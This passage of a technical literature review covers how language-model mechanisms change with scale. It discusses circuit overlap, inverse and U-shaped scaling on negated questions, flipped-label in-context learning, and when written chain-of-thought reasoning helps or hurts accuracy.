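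Other evidence suggests that model families have more in common than this. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, studied three GPT-2 models, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In all six, the information that determined which name the model chose passed through a small set of directions at two places, the repeated name and the end of the sentence. Flipping the state along these directions at either place made the model choose the wrong name. Schiffman then fitted a linear map for each model to predict how a change at the first place alters the state at the second. A map fitted to the same model explained 77% of the change at the second place on average, and a map fitted to another model still explained 60%.

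Schiffman examined only the directions that affect the answer, while Sun and Toneva compared the models' internal states more broadly. Models from different families could pass along the same information about the repeated name but compute or use it differently. Schiffman's comparison also left out Pythia, so the two results don't directly conflict.

A model's design can also affect how concentrated a circuit is. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) removed attention heads one at a time until a model lost 80% of its preference for the right name. This took two to five heads in Pythia models and only one in Qwen2.5 models, where groups of heads share some of their weights. The families also differ in training data, so the shared weights may not be the cause. In the two larger Qwen models, the crucial head was in the first layer, and removing that layer's attention also destroyed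 factual recall. The head may perform a general function that many tasks need.

### When is a circuit specific to a task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this possibility more systematically. They traced circuits for six tasks, including indirect objects, addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the total number of distinct parts in the two. When the parts were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the circuits that one standard method found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. But when they used two methods on the same task, the circuits had an overlap of only 0.23. If each circuit had 100 parts, about 72 would be shared between different tasks and 37 between methods.

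Removing a task's own circuit did hardly more damage than removing another task's, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points under the standard method and 5.4 under the other. Much of the overlap between circuits came from MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 parts shared by all six circuits were whole MLP blocks, each containing thousands of neurons that may have different functions. Addition was a partial exception, because removing the parts found only in its circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks.

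Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own neurons did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But those neurons made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example, so we can learn little from them about how the model handles the task in general. On the indirect object task, removing the task's own neurons had no effect on accuracy.

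These results weaken claims that two circuits are "the same" because they share many parts. Tigges and colleagues compared checkpoints using circuits of heads and MLP blocks, found with the same standard method. Any overlap between those circuits may come from the model reusing the same general-purpose MLP blocks, even if its way of choosing names changes. When two teams find different circuits in a small model and a large one, the difference may come only from their methods. This problem affects the three-step account less, because that account rests on tests of what each group of heads does. Li and Subramani also caution that two tasks can share parts without sharing an algorithm.

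A single circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, traced one circuit from a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. It reproduced 92% of Llama-3.1-8B's performance on the addition problems and 70% on the box questions. A circuit traced from the addition problems alone failed completely on the box questions, so the first circuit's success on both tasks doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

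Rai and colleagues then varied the wording or complexity of individual tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentence. In three models, they compared 21 pairs of indirect-object variants. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 3 pairs, and neither circuit did in 4. The stability that Tigges and colleagues found may therefore hold only for sentences like the 70 they tested. If a larger model had added a second mechanism for some sentences, that might appear only as a bigger circuit for the whole set, and larger models did have bigger circuits.

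### Sharing between languages

Larger models seem to share more of their features between languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model does. When the researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features for smallness, opposites and largeness were active each time, while other features tracked the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using.

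To compare Haiku with the smaller model, Anthropic's researchers measured the overlap in active features between paragraphs and their translations (Transformer Circuits Thread). For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Haiku's overlap exceeded the smaller model's by an especially large margin for languages that don't share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found that overlap also rises with the length of the passage, probably because the model builds up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text.

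A model that shares more features across languages may use one mechanism where a smaller model uses a separate one for each language. That would be a substantial change, but the comparison covers only two models, and it counts active features without measuring how much they contribute to answers. It therefore can't show whether mechanisms were replaced or reweighted. Size may also not be the only cause. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) found that the ratio of language-shared to language-specific neurons rose steadily from Qwen1.5-7B to Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, three generations of about the same size.

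### The choice of easy tasks

The main weakness of the evidence for stability is that the larger models were hardly better at the tasks. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could learn. All but the smallest model finished training with about the same performance, although these models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The study therefore shows that a model can be much larger and still use similar steps. It provides little evidence about what happens when a model improves at a task, which is when a change of mechanism seems most likely. If a small model already does a task well, a larger one has little to gain from another method. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may show a different pattern.

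How much performance varied with model size depends on the measure and the test sentences. Tigges and colleagues measured how strongly a model preferred one name to the other. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) also checked whether the right name was the model's top choice among all tokens. In that study, GPT-2 Small ranked the right name first only 13% of the time and preferred it to the wrong name in 57% of cases. The smallest models to do the task reliably had about 1 billion parameters. But Schiffman found that GPT-2 Small could do the task, so the choice of sentences probably matters. Venkatesh found a modest gain with size in Pythia. The average logit difference rose from 0.29 at 160 million parameters, which makes the right name about 1.3 times as likely as the wrong one, to 0.55 at 6.9 billion, which makes it about 1.7 times as likely.

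A better test needs a task that small models fail. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must anticipate "accountant". Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Those with 4 and 8 billion sometimes chose "an" correctly, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so more than 80% of the time.

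In the models that succeeded, features for the planned word helped produce "an", and switching them off made correct answers less likely. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had some of these features too, but far fewer were active when the models failed, and amplifying them greatly improved the results. In the smallest models, they were seldom active at all. The improvement from 4 to 14 billion parameters therefore looks like extension, with the same kind of feature becoming active more reliably. Between the smallest models and those with 4 billion parameters, the larger models seem to have gained a mechanism that the smallest ones barely had.

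This did not show up in the easy cases, where the right answer was "a", the more common word. Even the smallest models did well on these, and changing the planning features had almost no effect at any size. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models need planning mainly when they have to override their usual preference for "a". If they had tested only sentences that every model could complete, they would probably have missed the new mechanism.

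## Accuracy that falls and then rises as models grow

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, but accuracy rises again at still larger sizes on some of those tasks. Researchers call the decline *inverse scaling* and the fall and recovery *U-shaped scaling*. Accuracy curves are easy to collect because they require only a model's answers, so they can include commercial models whose weights are private. A U-shaped curve can appear because the largest models have replaced one mechanism with another, or because they have added a skill to those they already had, so the curve alone can't establish which happened.

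### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, describe a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. It attracted 99 submissions, of which 11 won prizes. The organizers tested the entries on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that took between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train. They proposed four causes:

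| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example | What larger models tend to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong memory of training text | 4 | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Write "fonder" |
| Imitation of human mistakes | 1 | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Answer no |
| An easier task that resembles the real one | 4 | Round 93786.33378597 to two significant digits | Round to two decimal places |
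| Misleading examples in the prompt | 2 | Judge whether a bet was wise, after examples in which every wise bet paid off | Judge by the outcome |

One of the tasks with an easier look-alike used ordinary multiple-choice questions with "not" inserted after "is". For example, a model had to say whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. In many model families, accuracy fell below 50% once training passed about 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The larger models must have learned something, because a model can't reliably choose the wrong answer, "dog", without knowing that a beagle is a dog.

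In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a Google model family, on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. With PaLM included, accuracy fell and then rose with model size on six tasks, still fell on four and rose steadily on one. Some of the recoveries were slight, and McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks where accuracy recovered, including the negated questions, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones.

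Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains a *distractor task*, an easier task whose answer is wrong for the real one. For the beagle question, the distractor task is to name what a beagle is. Small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they give its answer and score below chance. Large models can ignore the distractor task and do the real one. Wei and colleagues call this hypothesis speculative and did not test it.

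The shape of a curve depended on the prompt. When the prompt included one solved example, the four tasks that had shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. When the example included written reasoning, accuracy on negated questions rose steadily with model size. Changing the prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the same learned mechanisms can produce either a U-shaped curve or a rising one.

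### Splitting the task into two skills

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested the distractor account by measuring two skills separately. One was answering the original question. The other was telling a negated question from the original. These are the results for a series of OpenAI models, where guessing would score 50% in every column:

| Model | Original questions | Telling negated from original | Negated questions |
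|---|---|---|---|
| babbage | 47% | 49% | 53% |
| curie | 51% | 50% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 71% |

Davinci could answer the original questions but couldn't detect the negation, so it did worse than guessing on the negated ones. Its successors could do both, and accuracy recovered. The questions were chosen from sets on which accuracy on the originals clearly rises with model size, so the dip is probably deeper here than it would be for negated questions in general. Better training may also explain some of the recovery, since the later models are not simply larger versions of davinci.

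In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how often negation appeared in the training data. They trained GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews, each followed by a sentence saying that the review did, or did not, suggest the film was good or bad. When 0.01% of these sentences contained a negation, larger models did worse on negated test sentences. At 0.1%, accuracy fell and then rose as models grew, and at 1% it rose with size. The rarer negation is in training, the longer models take to learn it, and in the meantime they get better at the distractor task.

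### A bend without replacement

A simple formula shows how two growing skills can combine into a U. Let *d* be the chance that a model knows the fact behind a two-choice question, and *g* the chance that it heeds the "not". A model that doesn't know the fact guesses and is right half the time. A model that knows the fact is right only if it heeds the negation. So

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1-d}{2}+dg=\frac12+d\left(g-\frac12\right)$$

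| Model | Knows the fact (*d*) | Heeds the negation (*g*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 18% |
| Large | 0.95 | 0.9 | 88% |

Accuracy falls by 32 points and then rises by 70, even though both skills improve at every step. This happens because, in the second form of the formula, knowing more facts lowers the score when *g* is below one half.

This example is a case of extension, because the large model still uses its knowledge that a beagle is a dog and has added the ability to reject that answer. But replacement could produce the same three scores if the medium model only associated "beagle" with "dog", and the large one had discarded that association and worked out the meaning of the whole sentence instead. A U-shape alone therefore isn't evidence of replacement. A smooth curve doesn't rule replacement out either, since the modular addition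 network changed its mechanism while its training accuracy stayed at 100%.

Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent formula to illustrate their account, not to predict exact scores. For the last three models in their table, it gives 14%, 85% and 93%, while the actual scores were 31%, 56% and 71%. The formula correctly shows accuracy rising, but the two newest models scored well below its values. A model that can recognize a negated question evidently doesn't always use the negation when it answers.

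### Inside models that miss a "not"

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such failures in six open models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They used pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

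The models seem to process negation better than that measure suggests. In 95% to 98% of pairs, adding the negation shifted the model's preference toward the right answer, though often not far enough to change which answer scored higher. The researchers traced much of the problem to attention heads in the later layers, which promote words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" for "amphibian". When they blocked late-layer attention from bringing in information from the rest of the prompt, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8%. They report the result for whichever starting layer worked best, so the gain looks somewhat larger than it would on new prompts.

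These models therefore contain both a shortcut and a working negation mechanism that compete. A stronger model could improve only by reweighting these mechanisms, and its accuracy would jump once the negation mechanism outweighed the shortcut.

The problem persists in much newer models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then the same questions with a negation, so that any other city would be a suitable answer. When the models had answered the original question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer 48% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 60% of the time. Otherwise they repeated the original answer. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of changed answers rose with size, from 39% at 4 billion parameters to 47% at 12 billion and 63% at 27 billion.

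Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. This is the distractor effect within single questions, with stronger knowledge making the wrong answer harder to reject. Yoon and colleagues also found that the negation mechanism was active in failed cases but too weak. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, one attention head that helps retrieve the original answer normally gives over a third of its attention to "Spain" and similar words. Negation cut this share to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only to 17.2% when it failed. Doubling negation's effect on selected neurons in the failed cases made the model give a different answer about 41% of the time.

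The two studies disagree about how the mechanism works. Zhou and colleagues found that models mainly build a representation of the negated concept, such as solids and liquids for "not gas". Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the original answer and promote a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris for cities. The difference may come from the questions, which leave few options for "not gas" but thousands for "not the capital of Spain". Under either explanation, larger Gemma models could do better because the same mechanism has become stronger, but we can't confirm this from their answers alone.

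### Easy and hard questions in one average

Average performance that looks flat as models grow can also hide falls and rises. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) examines tasks on which performance stays level across many model sizes and then jumps. Wu and Lo tested 56 models and sorted the questions in each task by difficulty. To detect small changes, they measured the probability each model assigned to the correct option instead of counting correct answers.

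As training compute increased, scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. These opposite trends roughly canceled out until scores on the easy questions began their final rise, at about the same amount of compute where overall accuracy jumped. A sudden jump in average accuracy therefore doesn't require a sudden change of mechanism.

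However, Wu and Lo defined difficulty by how badly the models below the jump had done. A question could count as hard partly because those models chose the same wrong option by chance. The larger models' results weren't used to sort the questions, so some of their improvement on "hard" questions would have appeared even if the smaller models had done badly on them only by chance.

Wu and Lo suggest that distractor tasks cause the dip on hard questions. Their example is a physics question about where heat "doesn't flow". Smaller models gave an average probability of 29% to the option that would be right without the negation and 18% to the right one. But another wrong option also got 29%, so ignoring the negation can't be the whole explanation.

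### Following flipped labels

Larger models also differ from smaller ones in how they use examples that contradict what they have learned. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models of different sizes examples with swapped labels, as in the test on OLMo3 checkpoints. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get 0%.

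When the labels in the examples were swapped, small models mostly kept to the labels' usual meanings, and their accuracy fell only slightly. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, so it usually followed the examples. The same trend appeared in PaLM models, which had the same training data at every size. With meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", small models lost much more accuracy than large ones, because they depended more on the meanings of the normal labels.

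This looks like reweighting. The small picture-labeling network shifted from following its prompt to following memory during training, whereas larger language models give more weight to the prompt. But the large models may not use the examples the same way when the labels are normal, because the labels' prior meanings then also give the right answer.

Accuracy also depends on training after pretraining. Jerry Wei and colleagues found that PaLM models with extra training in following instructions were worse at following flipped labels, and even the largest did no better than guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary labels restored the ability at every size, even though none of those examples used flipped labels. If a weak and a strong model differ on this test, the cause may be their training after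 pretraining.

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) repeated the test on small models and concluded that they cannot flip their labels. About 52% of their predictions on two sets of film reviews matched the flipped labels, so the examples weakened the labels' usual meanings without overriding them. The paper also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, which would be the same for any model. The rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no prediction can match both when there are only two labels and every example has the wrong one.

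### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Reasoning models can also become less accurate when they write more before answering. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probabilities. With little or no reasoning, the models almost always answered two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90%.

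Every point on such a curve comes from the same weights, so no learned mechanism has replaced another. The points differ in the text that the model has written and now reads. In many of the longer traces, the model considered the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant numbers. When the task was to predict students' grades, longer reasoning led Claude Opus 4 to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Including examples of real students and their grades largely prevented this.

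It isn't always clear whether longer reasoning causes errors or confusion causes longer reasoning. The researchers gave DeepSeek R1 counting questions with five irrelevant statements in the prompt, let it choose how long to reason, and compared five attempts at each question. Accuracy fell from 70% on the shortest attempts to 30% on the longest. When they asked for different amounts of reasoning, the fall disappeared, so R1 may have written more because it was already confused. That would fit a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which finds across several studies that wrong answers tend to follow longer reasoning than right ones. It also finds that accuracy often rises with length at first and then declines.

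*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how a longer chain of thought could itself reduce accuracy. If a model has learned a rule imperfectly, each application of the rule can amplify the remaining error, so accuracy peaks after a certain number of steps. In this theory, better pretraining gives the model a more accurate version of the same rule, so it can take more steps before accuracy starts to fall.

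Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on tasks where larger models do worse than smaller ones. Gema and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of the prize-winning tasks, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose as the models reasoned for longer. On the question about John's pet, all three scored above 98% at every reasoning length.

Long answers might explain some inverse scaling across model sizes. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found 115 benchmark problems on which models with up to 10 billion parameters beat much larger ones. Asking for brief answers raised the larger models' accuracy on these problems by 26 points. On grade-school mathematics, they went from 13 points behind the small models to 8 points ahead. If long answers caused the errors, the larger models already had the skill but didn't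 show it under the usual prompt. But Hakim selected problems that the larger models had done badly on, so almost any change of prompt would probably have raised their scores. A fairer test would choose the problems using one set of models and try the short prompt on another.

### Behavioral tests that reveal more than a curve

Asking each question with and without negation can distinguish models that have the same accuracy for different reasons. Suppose two models both get 50% on negated questions. One has learned none of the facts, and the other has learned them all but applies the negation only half the time. On the plain questions, the first model scores 50% and the second 100%. Estimating *d* and *g* this way at each model size shows which skill changed.

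*On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) compares which questions different models get wrong, using 19 models that answer questions about images. On a jigsaw task with 150 questions, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters got 45 right that a 30-billion-parameter version got wrong, while the reverse happened on only 9. If the larger model had simply added skills to those of the smaller one, it should have gotten few of the questions wrong that the smaller one got right.

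But that larger model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so it isn't clearly the bigger of the two. Chance also produces many apparent reversals. Saxena and colleagues found that in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, a smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly than a larger one. Only about a third of the 375 were statistically significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Before treating questions that only the smaller model gets right as a sign of a new mechanism, researchers would need to know how often two models of the same size disagree when trained from different random starts.

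A model that always answers as if the negation weren't there is probably following a shortcut, while one whose answer varies between attempts may be running a sound procedure unreliably. Researchers have to ask each question several times to tell these apart, particularly with reasoning models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports that errors become less consistent as reasoning gets longer, in frontier models and the Qwen3 family. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) recommends distinguishing extra reasoning that only wastes effort from extra reasoning that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Final accuracy can't show whether a model never found the right answer or found it and then abandoned it.

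*Conflict items* are questions on which two candidate strategies give different answers, such as the prompts with flipped labels. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. One mentioned the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often responded as if they had been given the famous puzzle. Adding irrelevant statements tended to improve accuracy, most clearly for o3, apparently because the statements made the resemblance harder to detect. If o3's problem had been ignoring irrelevant text, adding more should have lowered its accuracy. A conflict item shows which strategy determines a model's answer, but not whether the other strategy has disappeared. Researchers can test that by checking whether the other strategy still shifts the model's preferences, as Zhou and colleagues did for negation.

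Researchers can also test whether a model has learned a general rule by changing the input in ways that should not affect the rule. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy changed dramatically when the same negation appeared as a prefix, as in "unlikely", instead of as the word "not". A larger model that handles both forms equally well may have acquired a more general mechanism, or it may have learned each form separately. To rule out separate learning, researchers would have to check whether disabling the parts of the model that process "not" also disrupts its handling of the prefix.

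## Whether reasoning models move the work from single passes into written steps

Each token a reasoning model writes becomes input for its next pass. A long answer can therefore draw on thousands of passes, while a model that answers at once must calculate its answer in one or a few. If reasoning models are more accurate because of steps carried out in the text, some of the work has moved out of the single pass.

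### The limit of a single pass

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps two of them at a time. A model reads the list of swaps and has to give the final order. It can combine neighboring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of following the swaps one by one. That takes 4 rounds for 16 swaps and 10 rounds for 1,024. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Unless there is a shortcut, a long enough list will need more rounds than those layers can carry out.

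Some tasks do have a shortcut. If each item in the list turned a dial by some amount, the order wouldn't matter and the model would need only the total, which attention can help compute by averaging over the whole list at once. With cups, the order can matter when two swaps share a position. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

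Complexity theorists don't yet know whether the cups have a shortcut. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that circuits in a class called TC⁰ can reproduce a single pass. These circuits have a fixed number of layers, but each gate can take a majority vote among any number of inputs. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) explains that tracking five rearranged objects is one of the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input gets longer. If the two classes differ, no transformer can track the cups through lists of every length in a single pass. Researchers conjecture that they differ but haven't proved it, so *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) states it as an assumption. But transformers whose internal numbers have a fixed precision fall into a weaker class that provably can't track the cups.

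Writing out the steps removes the limit. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the latest order. Feng and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for arithmetic expressions and linear equations. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) and Zhiyuan Li and colleagues (2024) showed more generally that a transformer with enough written steps can solve problems that no single pass can solve.

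The theory also implies that many tasks don't need written steps. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* sorts tracking problems by whether a program sets a variable once, overwrites it with a new value, increases it by a fixed amount, or swaps it with another variable. Under the same assumption, an idealized transformer can solve the first three kinds at any length in one pass, but not problems with swaps.

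### Tracking rearrangements with and without text

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the limit on small transformers. Each input listed up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce, and the network had to name their combined effect. Networks that wrote the running result after every item got every list right. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

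Other networks had to answer without writing out steps, although they were trained with the correct running result at every position. Networks with two layers could track about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110. Going from two layers to four nearly quadrupled the number of rearrangements, as combining items in pairs would.

Trained networks can do much less than theory allows. Networks that wrote only every second running result, or fewer, did no better than guessing, even though a four-layer network can combine about 30 rearrangements in one pass and should have been able to combine two. The researchers also tried a different set of 60 operations that a single pass can track in principle, and networks without written steps got only a quarter of the longest lists right. So when a model fails without written steps, the task may still be possible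 in one pass.

Large language models fall even further short. He, Fan and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the same problem as a series of rotations of an object, with a table of each rotation's effect. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B got 62% of four-rotation problems right and 29% of eight-rotation problems. With filler or no chain, no model exceeded 3% at any length. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, which is almost certainly deep enough to combine four rotations in a single pass. It probably never learned to look them up and combine them that way, and it can manage without this ability because it can work through them one at a time in writing.

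*Reasoning Primitives in Hybrid and Non-Hybrid LLMs* (2026) found an effect in the same direction on other tests of tracking and recall. Models trained to think in writing consistently beat versions trained only to follow instructions, often by large margins. Written steps make a solution possible, but they don't make tracking reliable at every length, because on long inputs the model has to carry out thousands of steps without an error. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models on lists of up to 64,000 changes. They did well when each change set or overwrote a value, but fell to chance on increments and swaps once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

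### Addition and multiplication

Arithmetic allows a more direct comparison with the single-pass mechanisms described earlier. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, gave models from 2025 calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use tools. These models could run with reasoning on, or with reasoning off or at its lowest setting:

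| Model | Addition, off | Addition, on | Multiplication, off | Multiplication, on | Tokens per multiplication, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 98% | 14% | 98% | 8,749 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 75% | 92% | 20% | 64% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 91% | 21% | 42% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 84% | 14% | 28% | 13,698 |

Reasoning helped a little with addition and far more with multiplication, but used thousands of tokens per calculation. Token use varies between models, though. GPT OSS 120B, which always reasons, got 87% of multiplications right with an average of 1,820 tokens.

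With reasoning off, the models still had some ability to multiply. Kreitner and colleagues also scored how many leading digits each answer got right before its first error. GPT-5's scores imply that its wrong answers at the lowest reasoning setting were still correct to about three leading digits on average. That would fit a model that estimates the size of the product in a single pass, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for sums, and uses written steps to work out the exact digits.

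The circular number codes found in language models help explain why addition is easier. A model can add on each circle separately, but multiplication mixes the digits. If *k* and *l* are the lists of digits of the two numbers, counted from the right, the total for position *t* before carrying is

$$\sum_{i+j=t} k_i\,l_j$$

To multiply 47 by 36, we add 7 × 6 = 42 units, 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 = 45 tens, and 4 × 3 = 12 hundreds, which gives 42 + 450 + 1,200 = 1,692. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers this way takes 225 products of single digits, and a middle digit of the answer depends on many of them. Kreitner and colleagues prove that with circular codes, each circle of the product depends on many circles of both inputs.

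But multiplication, unlike tracking cups, can be done in parallel. A model can compute all the digit products at once, and circuits of fixed depth can add them up however long the numbers are. So these models use text for multiplication because of how they were trained, and different training could change that.

### When "reasoning off" still means reasoning

Comparisons of this kind assume that a model with reasoning off doesn't reason in its answer. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that it often does. They asked 29 open models to give only the final answer. On both grade-school and competition mathematics, the models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time on average, and most of these longer answers contained a reasoning step.

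To prevent this, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode switched off, chain of thought raised accuracy on competition problems by 2.7 points over answers the model was merely asked to keep short, but by 16.0 points over answers forced in this way. The first comparison alone would suggest that Qwen4-Max does nearly everything in a single pass.

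This problem mostly doesn't affect the arithmetic results. With reasoning off or at its lowest setting, GPT-5 and DeepSeek v3.1 used 12 to 21 tokens per multiplication, about enough to write the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro used about 100, so it may have written out some intermediate steps. Even writing only the answer takes several passes, because these models write long numbers in pieces.

### Which other questions need the text

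Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped Qwen3-14B at fixed points in its reasoning and made it choose an answer to exam questions with up to ten options. Accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% after 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. The model could therefore answer about half of the questions from what it computed before writing anything, and the written reasoning helped with roughly another quarter.

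To test whether the content mattered, the researchers replaced each chain with an equally long one from a different question. Accuracy fell by about 18 points for both Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b. The models were therefore using the text's information about the question, not only the extra passes. Shuffled or random tokens reduced accuracy less, so reasoning from another question may also mislead a model.

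Written reasoning helps more in competition mathematics. He, Fan and colleagues let four open reasoning models finish their chains of thought, then replaced the chains with filler and made the models answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) measured the difficulty of 738 practical questions by how many thinking tokens Qwen3.8-27B needed to answer them correctly. The paper then tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options in a single pass, on the same questions. Jev got 99% right when Qwen needed fewer than 250 tokens, but only 50% when Qwen needed more than 4,000. The researchers dropped questions that Qwen usually got wrong, so the comparison somewhat favors written reasoning.

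A second experiment by Yang and colleagues shows that text can do more than supply extra sequential steps. Jev read a log in which many people joined and left projects, and had to say which projects one person still belonged to. With 16 changes for that person, it was right 53% to 80% of the time, depending on the length of the log. When the researchers deleted everyone else's entries, it was always right. A single pass could therefore combine the 16 changes but had trouble separating them from similar entries about other people. On questions with two or more changes, Qwen3.8-27B was right 77% of the time in one pass and 96% after thinking, perhaps because writing let it collect the relevant entries first.

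Models may gain nothing from writing out their reasoning on tasks that need few steps. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared models with and without thinking on tasks about the characters in words. With one solved example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 90% without thinking and 82% with it, and thinking made no difference for Gemma4-31B. Writing out steps adds opportunities for error when a single pass already handles the task.

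### Larger models do more before they write

As models grow, some work also seems to move the other way, from written steps into single passes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with and without a chain of thought. Larger models changed their answers less often when the chain was removed, both on most tasks and on addition problems of varying difficulty. Large models may be able to do some sums in a single pass that small models have to work through in writing.

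Larger models don't necessarily rely less on text overall. When He, Fan and colleagues removed the chains of thought on MATH-500, four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters still got 13% to 33% of the problems right, with the largest doing best. But the part of their accuracy that depended on the chain stayed roughly constant, at 52 to 60 percentage points, because the larger models solved more problems in one pass and harder ones in writing.

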